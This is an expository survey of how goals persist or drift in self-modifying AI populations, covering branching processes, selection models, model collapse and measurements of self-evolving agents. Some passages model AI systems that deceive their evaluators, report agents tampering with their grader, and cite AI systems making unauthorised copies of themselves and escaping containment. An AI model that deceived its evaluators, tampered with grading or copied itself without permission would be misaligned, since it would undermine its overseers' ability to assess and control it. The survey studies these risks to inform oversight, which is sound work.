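A *branching process* describes a population in which each member lives for one generation and leaves a random number of successors, independently of the others. Suppose first that every successor is an exact copy. Let d be the probability that the lineage of a single system eventually dies out. If the system has k successors, all k of their lineages have to die out, which has probability dᵏ. Averaging over k gives

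d = p₀ + p₁d + p₂d² + ...,

where pₖ is the probability of having k successors. This equation always has the solution d = 1, but the correct solution is the smallest one that is not negative. If the average number of successors is at most 1, the smallest solution is 1 and extinction is certain. The only exception is a system that has exactly one successor every time. If the average is above 1, the lineage may survive for ever.

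For example, suppose the number of successors has a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with mean 1.5. The equation becomes

d = exp(1.5(d − 1)),

and its smallest solution is about 0.42. Most of the risk comes early. The first system has no successors with probability 22%, and the chance of extinction within two generations is already 31%. If ten systems start independently, the chance that all their lineages die out is only 0.016%.

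If a population starts with one system, and each system leaves a Poisson-distributed number of successors with a mean of exactly 1, the average population size stays at 1 forever, yet extinction is certain. After 1,000 generations, only about 0.2% of such populations still exist, and these have about 500 members on average.

### Infinitely many designs

Copies may differ from their parents, so a population can contain many designs. If there are finitely many designs and each can lead to every other, a single growth factor determines whether extinction is certain. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists the average number of successors of each design that a parent of each design produces. *Extinction probabilities of branching processes with countably infinitely many types* (Hautphenne, Latouche and Nguyen, 2012) explains that extinction is certain if the factor is at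 most 1, and that otherwise the population may survive.

When there are infinitely many designs, extinction can mean *global extinction*, in which the whole population dies out, or *partial extinction*, in which every design disappears, although the population may live on. In Harris's tree of programs, for example, each generation consists of programs that have never existed before, so no design lasts, however fast the population grows.

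Every design can also disappear when systems can still return to earlier designs. Suppose the number of changes follows the up-and-down walk with p = 0.6 along every line of descent. A single line eventually leaves level 0 for good, and the chance that it is there after n rewrites shrinks roughly like 0.98ⁿ. If each system has m successors on average, the average number of descendants at level 0 after n rewrites changes roughly like (0.98m)ⁿ. Hautphenne and colleagues prove that partial extinction, in which every design eventually disappears, is certain exactly when a growth factor of this kind is at most 1.

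With m = 1.01, the factor is 0.99. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the population has a 2% chance of surviving forever, but even if it does, every level eventually empties permanently. With m = 1.05, the factor is 1.03, and in any population that survives, some descendants keep returning to level 0, a design that a single system would leave for good.

Applying this to goals requires grouping the designs. *Extinction probabilities in branching processes with countably many types* (2020) defines *local extinction* for any set of designs, such as all those with a given goal. The goal can survive even if each of these designs dies out, but it may be hard to determine whether it does. *Extinction in lower Hessenberg branching processes with countably many types* (2017) reports that no general criterion is known for whether the whole population dies out when every design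 is certain to disappear.

Hautphenne and colleagues also show that a population with infinitely many types can be certain to die out even while its average size grows without bound. For example, suppose a system in generation k has 4ᵏ⁺¹ successors with probability 1/(2 × 4ᵏ) and otherwise has none. Each system has two successors on average, so the average population doubles every generation. But when a system does have successors, the expected number of those with successors of their own is only 1/2. Starting from one system, the average population after ten generations is 1,024, but the chance that any systems remain is less than one in a thousand.

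### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen, who studied self-copying molecules in the 1970s, found that a design can survive only if it is copied accurately enough. Suppose that each system has 1.5 successors on average, and each successor is an exact copy with probability 0.6. Modified systems also have 1.5 successors on average but never turn back into the original. Each original system then has 0.9 exact copies on average, so the original design is certain to disappear. After 20 generations, the average number of exact copies is 0.12, but the average number of descendants is about 3,300. The design could last only if its copying accuracy were above 1/1.5, or two thirds.

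The original design can also become negligible without disappearing. Suppose that its accuracy is 0.75 and that modified systems have 1.2 successors each. The number of original systems then grows by 12.5% per generation on average, but the number of modified ones grows by at least 20%, so the share of originals tends to zero. To keep a positive share, the original needs an accuracy above 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. Biologists usually state Eigen's *error threshold* in this relative form.

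The threshold limits how long a design can be if every part is equally likely to change. Suppose the original has 1.5 times as many successors as its modified versions, and each line of code has a one-in-a-million chance of changing per copy. The original can keep a positive share only if it has fewer than about 405,000 lines. Computers copy files far more accurately than this, so the changes that matter in self-modifying AI systems are mostly deliberate rewrites.

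A goal can survive less accurate copying than a complete design can, because many modified copies may still keep the goal. In the first example, 40% of successors have a modified design. If only one in ten of these has lost the goal, and all designs with the goal behave alike, each system with the goal has an average of 1.44 successors that keep it. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the goal survives for ever with probability 54%.

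A single line of rewrites with the same 4% hazard would be certain to lose its goal eventually, and would have a 1.7% chance of keeping it for 100 rewrites. In the population, about 1.7% of systems still have the goal after 100 generations if systems with other goals reproduce equally well. Copying gives the goal a good chance of lasting forever, but only in a shrinking minority of systems. The goal remains common only if systems that have it leave more successors than systems that do not.

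### Selection among random changes

Biologists call a design's average number of successors its *fitness*. Without mutation, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. This is Fisher's theorem, which Harris derives before presenting his own model. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, two thirds of the population has fitness 2, and the mean has risen by 0.25/1.5 to about 1.67.

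Mutation adds a second term, which is usually negative because most random changes do harm. A design with the highest fitness may therefore lose to one whose modified copies remain nearly as fit. In Harris's example, designs vary continuously, and fitness has the shape of a hill around the best design. If designs vary in two directions, the population grows at 38% of the peak fitness when a typical mutation is as large as the width of the hill, and at 90% when it is a tenth of that width. A population on the broader hill therefore grows faster than one on the narrower hill, even if the narrower hill is twice as high. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

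### Harris's model of self-designing systems

Harris expects AI systems to evolve differently, because a successor may have little in common with its parent after a single step. In his model, published in April 2026, selection acts on his one-way tree of programs. The fitness f(x) is the computing power that humans give to the descendants of program x, and they may base it on measured performance or on their own judgement. If aₜ(x) is the amount of program x in generation t, and P is the transition kernel, then

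aₜ₊₁(y) = Σₓ aₜ(x) f(x) P(x, y).

This is the equation for a single Markov chain with an extra factor f(x). Each generation multiplies the total amount by the mean fitness, and a program's share of the population is its amount divided by the total. The amounts are averages, so the model leaves out extinction by chance.

#### Lineage exponents

What matters in the long run is the *lineage exponent*, the factor by which a program's lineage grows per generation. It is the limit, as t grows, of the t-th root of the total amount of descendants after t generations. (If fitness keeps alternating between long periods of 1 and much longer periods of 2, for example, there may be no such limit, and Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent.)

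A program with high fitness can have a low lineage exponent. Suppose program A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 1.1. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing, so B's lineage overtakes it after 13 generations and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

Harris proves that a descendant never has a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor. If y descends from x, the lineage of x includes the lineage of y, so x's lineage is at least as large as y's, apart from a delay and a constant factor, which do not affect the growth factor. Selection can therefore only preserve the first program's potential or lose part of it.

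In one of his examples, the first program has fitness 1 and every program has two equally likely successors. Fitness rises or falls by 1/2 in the first step, by 1/4 in the second, by 1/8 in the third, and so on. The lineage exponent of the first program is 2, although no program has a fitness of 2. A single step down permanently lowers the exponent. For example, after a fall to 1/2 in the first step, no later program can reach a fitness of 1. The population therefore concentrates increasingly on descendants of programs that improved at every early step.

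#### When fitness rises and when it does not

Fitness can fall to zero in this model even though humans control the resources. Suppose each program can design only one successor, and successive programs have fitness 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Humans can withhold computing power from these programs, but they have no better programs to give it to.

One way to prevent such a decline is to require every program to have at least a probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, a condition Harris calls *η-preservation*. Programs can meet it by proposing themselves as successors with probability η. Under this condition, the population's long-run growth factor is at least ηf*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs can reach.

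The mean fitness can still oscillate forever. In a version of Harris's example with η = 0.5, there is a main line of programs with fitness 1. Half of the successors of each main-line program continue the main line, and the other half all have fitness 0 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, alternating. Half of the successors of a program with fitness 0.5 also have fitness 0.5, and the rest have fitness 0. The mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625. The geometric mean of these two values is 0.5, which equals the guaranteed minimum.

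A stronger condition, *η-locking*, rules out such oscillations. Every program must produce a locked copy with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies of itself. Harris proves that under η-locking, if f* is finite, the mean fitness tends to f* and the share of programs with fitness close to f* tends to 1.

To prove this, choose any level a below f* but above (1 − η)f*. Some locked copies have a fitness above a, so they multiply by more than a in every generation. Consider the rest of the population:

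- A program with fitness at most a multiplies by at most a.
- An unlocked program with fitness above a turns at least a share η of its successors into locked copies with fitness above a. The others amount to at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a.

The rest of the population therefore grows by a factor of at most a, and the locked copies with fitness above a eventually make up almost all of it. Since a can be as close to f* as one likes, the mean fitness tends to f*.

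Although fitness converges, the distribution over programs never does. Harris counts each locked copy as a new program in the tree, so the population moves to entirely new programs in every generation. Often the distribution would keep changing even if identical copies counted as the same program. Suppose that the n-th program on a main line has fitness n/(n + 1), that 10% of its successors are locked copies and that the rest continue the main line. The mean fitness tends to 1, and almost all programs are eventually locked copies. But later copies are slightly fitter and keep replacing earlier ones. After 10,000 generations, most of the population consists of copies of programs from around generation 300, and that generation number keeps growing.

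This means the most common goal in the population can change even if every locked line keeps its goal forever. The theorem determines only fitness, so it does not determine which goal will prevail if designs with different goals can come equally close to f*.

The guarantee also fails if fitness is unbounded. Suppose main-line programs improve so fast that each one outweighs everything before it, and that 10% of its successors are locked copies, 10% continue the main line and 80% have fitness 0. Almost 80% of each generation then has fitness 0, although mean fitness grows without limit. Harris proves that under η-locking with unbounded fitness, mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values, but leaves open whether it can keep returning to low ones.

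#### What follows for alignment

Humans care about a program's utility, which may be only loosely related to its fitness. Harris assumes that the utility of a population is the average utility of its programs. Let μ(f) be the expected utility of a program with fitness f. If f* is finite, η-locking holds, and μ is bounded and continuous, then the population's expected utility tends to μ(f*). How good this outcome is for humans depends on how useful the fittest programs are to them.

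Rare programs can dominate the average utility if there is no limit to the harm they can do. If one program in a million has a utility of minus one billion and all others have a utility of 1, the average is about −999. In an extreme example from Harris, utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a single program with fitness 0 makes the average minus infinity. Fitness can still converge in such cases, because convergence requires only that the share of such programs tend to zero.

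Harris also considers evaluators that a program can deceive. Suppose fitness is the sum of one part from genuine capability and one from deception, and a program passes on the two traits independently. If capability can add at most 10 units and deception at most 2, then with η-locking the mean fitness tends to 12, so both parts must tend to their maximum. This result depends on a program being able to increase one part without reducing the other. If deception took computing power away from useful work, the best combination might include little or no deception.

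He suggests that allocating resources by automated tests instead of human judgement may reduce selection for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Automated grading therefore also needs protection against manipulation.

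Harris calls his conclusions provisional and the model extremely simplified. The programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to each other or to human behaviour. They also cannot merge or reuse parts of earlier programs, whereas many working systems do this with their archives of past designs.

### Does selection favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that pursue their own spread with little regard for people. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and he expects AI development to have all three. Companies adapt systems to different tasks, copy the designs that work and abandon the rest. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better.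 Companies that insist on stricter rules or closer supervision will lose to those that do not. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs docile by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks's definition covers such breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, which nobody directs. They agree that AI systems would become dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human control and competed for resources over many generations.

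Boudry and Friederich also dispute that commercial competition makes technology less safe, pointing out that aviation and nuclear power have become much safer because customers, regulators and courts penalised accidents. They concede that general AI can fail in more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but note that breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes.

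Their examples refute the claim that competition always favours selfish systems. For AI, the outcome depends on whether the people who allocate resources can recognise the systems they want. Suppose that systems with the intended goal have 1.5 successors on average, of which 1% lose the goal. If evaluators recognise systems that have lost it and allow them only 1.2 successors, the share of systems with the goal settles at

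(1.5 × 0.99 − 1.2) / (1.5 − 1.2) = 95%.

Breeding can thus keep a goal common indefinitely, even with a constant hazard.

Now suppose that one in a hundred of the systems that lose the goal can still pass every test, and that all its successors inherit this ability. These systems have 1.5 successors each on average, while a system with the goal has 1.485 that keep it. They start as one in 10,000 new successors, equal the systems with the goal in number after about 460 generations, and eventually make up almost the whole population, even though humans control all reproduction throughout.

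Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to deceive its breeders for selfish reasons, and that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to increase gradually over many generations without the designers ever noticing. But neither Harris's model nor this calculation requires selfish intentions. Deception can be any inherited trait that earns a system more resources than it deserves, and such a trait can spread by selection even if it appears in a single step. The calculation assumes that evaluators never improve their tests. Boudry expects the opposite in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. His objection is strong as long as the companies can detect the deception.

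#### Breeding or an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They worry more about the transition between the two. When anyone can copy and modify a published model, many users with different aims influence what spreads. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied preferences made it less likely that one dangerous type would prevail everywhere. This is a reason to expect variety, but a few users could still release a system that can copy itself.

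*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. The paper accepts that evolution did not produce these abilities. But if systems can already copy themselves, an escape could start the kind of evolution that both sides consider dangerous.

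Boudry, who supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, expects defenders to contain escaped systems, as they have contained computer viruses. Containment depends on the same threshold as extinction. Suppose an escaped system would make 1.5 copies on average, but defenders delete 40% of them before they can copy themselves. That leaves an average of 0.9 copies, so the lineage is certain to die out if its members do not change.

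The lineage still has about ten members on average before it disappears. Suppose each new copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a variant that defenders delete only half as often. Such a variant has 1.2 surviving copies on average and, if the number of surviving copies follows a Poisson distribution, a 31% chance of founding a lineage that lasts for ever. A single escape therefore has about a 0.3% chance of leading to a permanent population, so about three in 1,000 independent escapes would do so. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria.

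#### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao show that selection can also favour systems that benefit humans, even if helping reduces immediate reproduction. Systems in the same lineage often share model weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable all of them. If people are more likely to restore systems that have helped them, helping protects the lineage against such failures.

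For example, suppose that in nine out of ten generations, a self-interested system makes 2 copies and a helpful one makes 1.5. In the tenth, a shared failure occurs, and people restore every helpful system but no self-interested one. If a share s of a lineage is helpful in every generation, its long-run growth factor is

(2 − 0.5s)^0.9 × s^0.1.

The lineage grows fastest, by 55% per generation, with the mixture at s = 0.4. A lineage with only helpful systems grows by 44% per generation, and one without any dies out at the first failure.

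This advantage disappears if self-interested systems recover too easily. In the example, selection favours no helpfulness once more than about 31% of them survive a failure. They may survive because people restore the wrong systems or because the systems can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find the same two weaknesses in their model, and add that people may stop rewarding helpful systems if others share the benefits without sharing the effort. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little for humans to survive. Helpfulness imposed by strict human control may also disappear after the controls end.

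### Could systems design successors with exactly the same values?

Finnveden and colleagues have argued that advanced AI could preserve values almost perfectly. If every successor had exactly its parent's values, selection could no longer change the values within a lineage, but it could still change which lineages are common. If some values led to faster growth than others, lineages with those values would come to dominate the population.

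A sufficiently capable system might avoid this disadvantage by first gaining resources in the same way as its fastest competitors, then using them for its own aims later. If all systems did this without any loss, the initial mixture of values would last.

A system has to check its successors to ensure that they share its values, but it can skip these checks if its only goal is to have many successors. Suppose the checks are perfect but reduce the average number of successors per system by 2%, from 1.5 to 1.47. A lineage that uses them keeps its values exactly and can grow without limit, but its size relative to lineages that skip them halves about every 34 generations. This happens even if the faster lineages share no values with one another, as long as they keep growing.

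This disadvantage depends on how many resources checking uses. Careless lineages also waste resources on successors that do not work or that turn against each other, so moderate checks may save at least as much as they use. Competition would favour perfect checks only if each additional check did the same. Otherwise, a careful lineage can keep its share only if someone prevents the others from outgrowing it. Müller and colleagues recommend centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says this control "needs to be absolute and complete". Such control would stop faster lineages from taking over if the people in charge can tell which systems have the values they want to preserve.

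## What has been measured in systems that train or rewrite their successors?

The populations in the previous section exist only in mathematical models. The real systems closest to the theory are generative models trained on text or images from earlier models. Each model replaces its predecessor, so the series is a chain of rewrites, and in simple cases one can write down every transition probability. Researchers have also studied agents that edit their own code or memory, but those experiments are mostly shorter and measure performance or safety more often than goals.

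### Models that learn from earlier models' output

Suppose 1% of a data set belongs to a rare category. A model learns this share and generates 1,000 new examples. The next model estimates the share from those examples alone and generates 1,000 more, and so on. The number of rare examples in each generation is then a Markov chain on 0, 1, ..., 1,000. Both 0 and 1,000 are absorbing states, because a model that has seen no rare examples never produces any, and a model that has seen only rare examples produces nothing else.

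The chain can reach both a share of 0 and a share of 1 from every other state, so it is certain to end at one of them. Each generation leaves the category's share unchanged on average, so the average final share is still 1%. Since the final share is either 0 or 1, the category takes over with probability 0.01 and disappears with probability 0.99. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that a category with initial share q is lost with probability 1 − q. Sampling error can cause this loss without any bias against the category, because a category whose share reaches 0 cannot return.

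A single generation misses the category completely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, so the loss usually comes after the share has wandered down over many generations. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive an approximation for the time this takes. If each generation has N examples, a category with a small share p has disappeared by generation t with probability

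exp(−2Np/t).

In the example, 2Np is 20. The category therefore has a 50% chance of being gone by generation 29 and an 82% chance by generation 100. Doubling the number of examples would double these times but not change the final outcome.

Benati and colleagues tested their theory on a small neural network that learned to predict a random sequence with 30 possible states and then retrained on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per generation. Across 100 runs, the network lost its first state after 310.5 generations on average, and the distribution of these times closely matched the theory. Each run continued until a state disappeared, so the experiment observed absorption directly. Benati and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work.

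#### A steady inflow of real data

The long-run outcome depends on whether real data keep arriving. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) models a process in which each example comes from the real source with probability a and from the current model otherwise. If a is zero, all examples eventually become identical. For any positive a, the process has a stationary distribution, under which the model's output matches the real data on average. There may be several stationary distributions, but there is only one when there are finitely many categories and all of them occur in the real data, because any mix of examples can then follow any other.

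The real data bring a lost category back, as restoring the original design brought the chain back in an earlier example, but the category can be missing for a long time when few examples are real. The 1% category is missing from about 2% of generations if 10% of the 1,000 examples are real on average, and from about 44% if only 1% are. In both cases it always comes back, and it averages 1% of the examples in the long run.

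#### What later work changed

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text from the one before. They ran nine generations and repeated the series five times. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34. Without any original data, later generations worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, they worsened only slightly.

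Their paper concluded that indiscriminate training on generated data causes irreversible defects. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that 28 publications on the subject use eight different definitions of collapse. They point out that in the language-model runs from an earlier version of the paper they dispute, the error rose, then fell, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Under a definition that requires the error to grow without limit, these models did not collapse.

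A mathematical example from the same work shows how much the definition matters. Each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero with probability 1, but that the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth to the mean wandering away at random. However, the growth is in an average over runs, and rare runs dominate that average. With 100 samples per generation, the variance in a typical run shrinks by about 1% per generation, so the mean moves in ever smaller steps and settles in almost every run.

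The most important change was to the assumption that new data replace old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. If each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the test error kept rising. If the output was added to all earlier data, including the original stories, the error stayed the same or fell. Their analysis of linear models explains the difference:

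| Training data for each generation | Error that generation i adds | Total error after n generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | constant | grows like n |
| Latest synthetic data only, in ever larger amounts | proportional to 1/i | grows like log n |
| All data so far, including the original | proportional to 1/i² | stays bounded |

This is the same distinction as the one between a constant hazard and hazards that fall like 1/t or 1/t². More data is not enough, because the early data must also keep their influence. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for linear regression from averages to single runs. With probability 1, the error diverges when new data replace the old and does not diverge when data accumulate.

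Accumulating data does not always prevent degradation. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error of image models still rose slowly. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but constructs others that collapse severely anyway. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that error generally stays above what real data alone would achieve unless the synthetic share of the data tends to zero. The error can still remain bounded, so a system could settle into a stable pattern that is worse than its starting point.

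#### Random loss and selection in recursive text

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates random loss from the effect of choosing what to publish. (The "drift" in the title is the geneticists' word for random loss through sampling.) The paper uses *n-gram* models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. In the simplest case, which ignores context, a fraction α of a public collection of text gives way to M newly generated words in each generation. A word with share μ keeps the same share on average, with a variance of

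α²μ(1 − μ)/M,

and the new text omits it completely with probability (1 − μ)ᴹ. With α = 1, this is the chain from the beginning of this section. Replacing only 10% of the text at a time makes the variance 100 times smaller, so the change takes roughly 100 times as long, but the share still tends to 0 or 1.

An infinitely large collection has no sampling error. Riis proves that, without this error, a distribution of n-word sequences reproduces itself exactly if and only if it is a mixture of endlessly repeating cycles of words. With an alphabet of two symbols and sequences of three, there are six basic cycles, and their mixtures form a four-dimensional set. Each mixture is an absorbing state of the noise-free process. The original text has no special status among these mixtures, so a collection that has changed has no tendency to change back.

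Riis then lets the models look L words ahead before choosing the next one. If they simply publish what they generate, the text loses all structure that an n-gram model cannot reproduce, and looking ahead no longer helps. If publication rewards a quality that requires longer structure, some of that structure survives. Riis proves that the surviving structure, measured in bits, cannot exceed L log₂ s, where s is the size of the alphabet. In a computation over 40 generations, with L = 2 and s = 5, the measure fell almost to zero in the first case and levelled off above zero in the second. The paper gives two values for this level, 2.57 and 0.109, both below the limit of 4.64. Both processes levelled off, so a plateau alone does not show that anything valuable has survived.

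In another test, Riis fitted a three-word model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and regenerated 120,000 words or word parts in each of ten generations. Without selection, rare word sequences vanished and the text became more generic. Filtering for sequences that could continue for five more steps preserved usable contexts for the model but made the text more repetitive.

#### Predicting six generations from one

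In many experiments, running a long series of generations is impractical, but a single step can be measured many times. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) do this for image models and simpler generators in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. Each generation trains on 128 examples, with a fixed number of fresh real ones. They measure how a model responds to different mixes of training data, build a transition kernel from the results, and use it to predict the chance that the most typical examples of a rare category will have lost over half their original share after six generations.

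The predicted probabilities were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten simple generators. They were off by 16.4 points for the tenth because its response changed from round to round. A kernel measured at the start can therefore predict later generations only if the kernel stays the same.

The image experiments also show why it matters how states are grouped. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A coarse map from designs to goals could hide a similar loss. Six rounds are too few to determine the type of chain. The lost examples could plausibly return because real data keeps flowing in, and the study explicitly allows for such recoveries.

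### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of editable code around a fixed language model. In each iteration, the system selects an agent from an archive, lets it edit its own code, and tests the result. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 iterations, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

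Every agent in the archive keeps a positive chance of selection, so old designs remain available, much like Harris's locked copies. But this is a weak kind of return. Suppose one agent joins the archive in each iteration and all are equally likely to be selected. The original agent's chance of selection at iteration t is then 1/t. These chances sum to infinity, so the system selects the original infinitely often, but on average only about five times in the first 80 iterations and 14 times in the first million.

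After iteration n, the probability that the original is not selected again until after iteration N is n/N. The average wait is therefore infinite, as in a null recurrent chain. The actual selection rule favours agents with high scores and few descendants, which changes these probabilities. The system would have to reserve a fixed share of selections for the original to keep that share constant as the archive grew.

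#### What happens without the archive

The version closest to a single Markov chain has no archive, and each new agent replaces its parent. *Hyperagents* compares the two arrangements in five runs of 100 iterations each. On predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, the median score rose from 0 to 0.710 with the archive and stayed at 0 without it. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, it rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with the archive and to 0.116 without. (The initial score of 0 came from answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain consisted of learning the format.)

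The runs without an archive also varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval for the median of 0 to 0.56 on the paper task. Without an archive, a bad rewrite handicaps every later version, whereas a system with an archive can start again from an earlier one. On 50 coding tasks, the system with the archive improved from 14% to 34% in 80 iterations. *Hyperagents* states that its results, which come from fixed tasks and fixed language models, do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

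*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), another successor, lets agents learn from comparisons. It shows an agent several of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch. With a fixed open-weight language model, this raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

Their theoretical model represents an agent as a list of features, each either right or wrong. An edit may correct a wrong feature or spoil a right one, so the number of errors rises and falls like the walk in earlier sections, with odds that depend on the current number of errors. In a simplified version without selection, each edit examines one random feature. If it corrects a wrong feature with probability 0.5 and spoils a right one with probability 0.05, the long-run share of wrong features is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, whatever the starting point. The list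 has a fixed length, so the design space is finite and the model cannot represent a system that grows for ever.

None of these scores is enough to determine which type of chain the designs follow. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the code keeps growing and never returns to an earlier version. The scores also do not measure whether an agent's goal has changed, because an agent with a different goal could still solve the test problems.

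### Measuring change from the initial model

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) compares every cycle with the initial model instead of the previous cycle, because small changes can add up. The study used the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 cycles per task. In each cycle, the model answers the task, and an evaluation of that answer becomes part of the prompt for the next attempt.

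The Goal Drift Index combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), vocabulary (0.12), format (0.21) and the overall distribution of answers (0.29). The index rose at first and levelled off by cycles 3 to 5. Its averages in the three areas were between 0.32 and 0.35, below the researchers' limit of 0.44. Quality improved by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the researchers' constraints occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

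This plateau is weak evidence that goals stabilise. The index measures how different the answers are, and a better answer to a programming problem may differ a lot from the first one while serving the same goal. Three of the four parts of the index cannot exceed 1, so they must eventually level off. Even within the 20 cycles, a linear fit gave a rising trend for 68 of the 189 tasks.

It is also unclear which runs the plateau describes. Under the stated rules, a run stops when the index passes its limit, so the later averages would include only runs that had stayed below it. Those averages could be stable even if runs kept failing at a steady rate, as in the earlier example of robust and fragile designs. But Sahoo and colleagues count 3,780 cycles in total, exactly 20 for each task, which would mean that no run stopped early. They also report the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one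 place and 91.5% in another.

### Safety changes in self-evolving agents

Other studies test whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) called this problem *misevolution* and distinguished four things that an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe through changes to each of the four. For example, SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Two measurements cannot show whether the rate would keep rising with more self-training.

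*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracks how often models from three families refuse harmful requests while one of two self-evolution algorithms modifies them. Refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, and stabilised at around 70–75% by step 500. The paper nevertheless predicts that longer runs will cause further losses.

These data are evidence against a constant rate of loss. Loss slowed over the course of the refusal experiment, whereas a constant rate matching the first 200 steps would have brought the refusal rate down to between 55% and 65% by step 500. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a loss of 1% per generation compounds to 40% after 50 generations, but that figure is calculated, not measured.

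The slowdown has at least two explanations with very different long-run results. The models might lose and regain refusals at rates that balance at about 72%, and the refusal rate would then stay there. Alternatively, the first 200 steps might remove the refusals that are easy to lose, while the rest disappear at 0.005% per step. The refusal rate would then fall by less than two more percentage points in 500 steps, which is hard to notice, but would be below 30% after 20,000.

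*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in household and web environments and measured the success rate of attacks every 20 steps in the household environment. The rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, so a plateau in the shorter runs was not a reliable sign of the end state.

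*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) finds that severe losses of capability concentrate in a small number of runs, so average performance can improve while a few agents deteriorate badly. It also measures how well a check on proposed updates works, with and without safeguards. The safeguards made the check more cautious. They cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but they also made the agents miss 16.5% of improvements, compared with none before. They did not make the check more accurate, since its verdict agreed with later performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time with or without them.

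#### How much a run of 500 steps can reveal

Even an ideal measurement of distance could not identify the type of chain from one run of this length. The earlier walk, with a mean step of c/k at distance k, is null recurrent for c = 0.4 and transient for c = 1. After 500 rewrites, its average distance from the start is roughly 26 steps for c = 0.4 and roughly 36 for c = 1, with a standard deviation of about 15 between runs in both cases. With five runs of each, the expected difference between the averages would be only about one standard error. The 20 cycles of SAHOO and the 80 to 100 iterations of the code-writing agents are even less informative.

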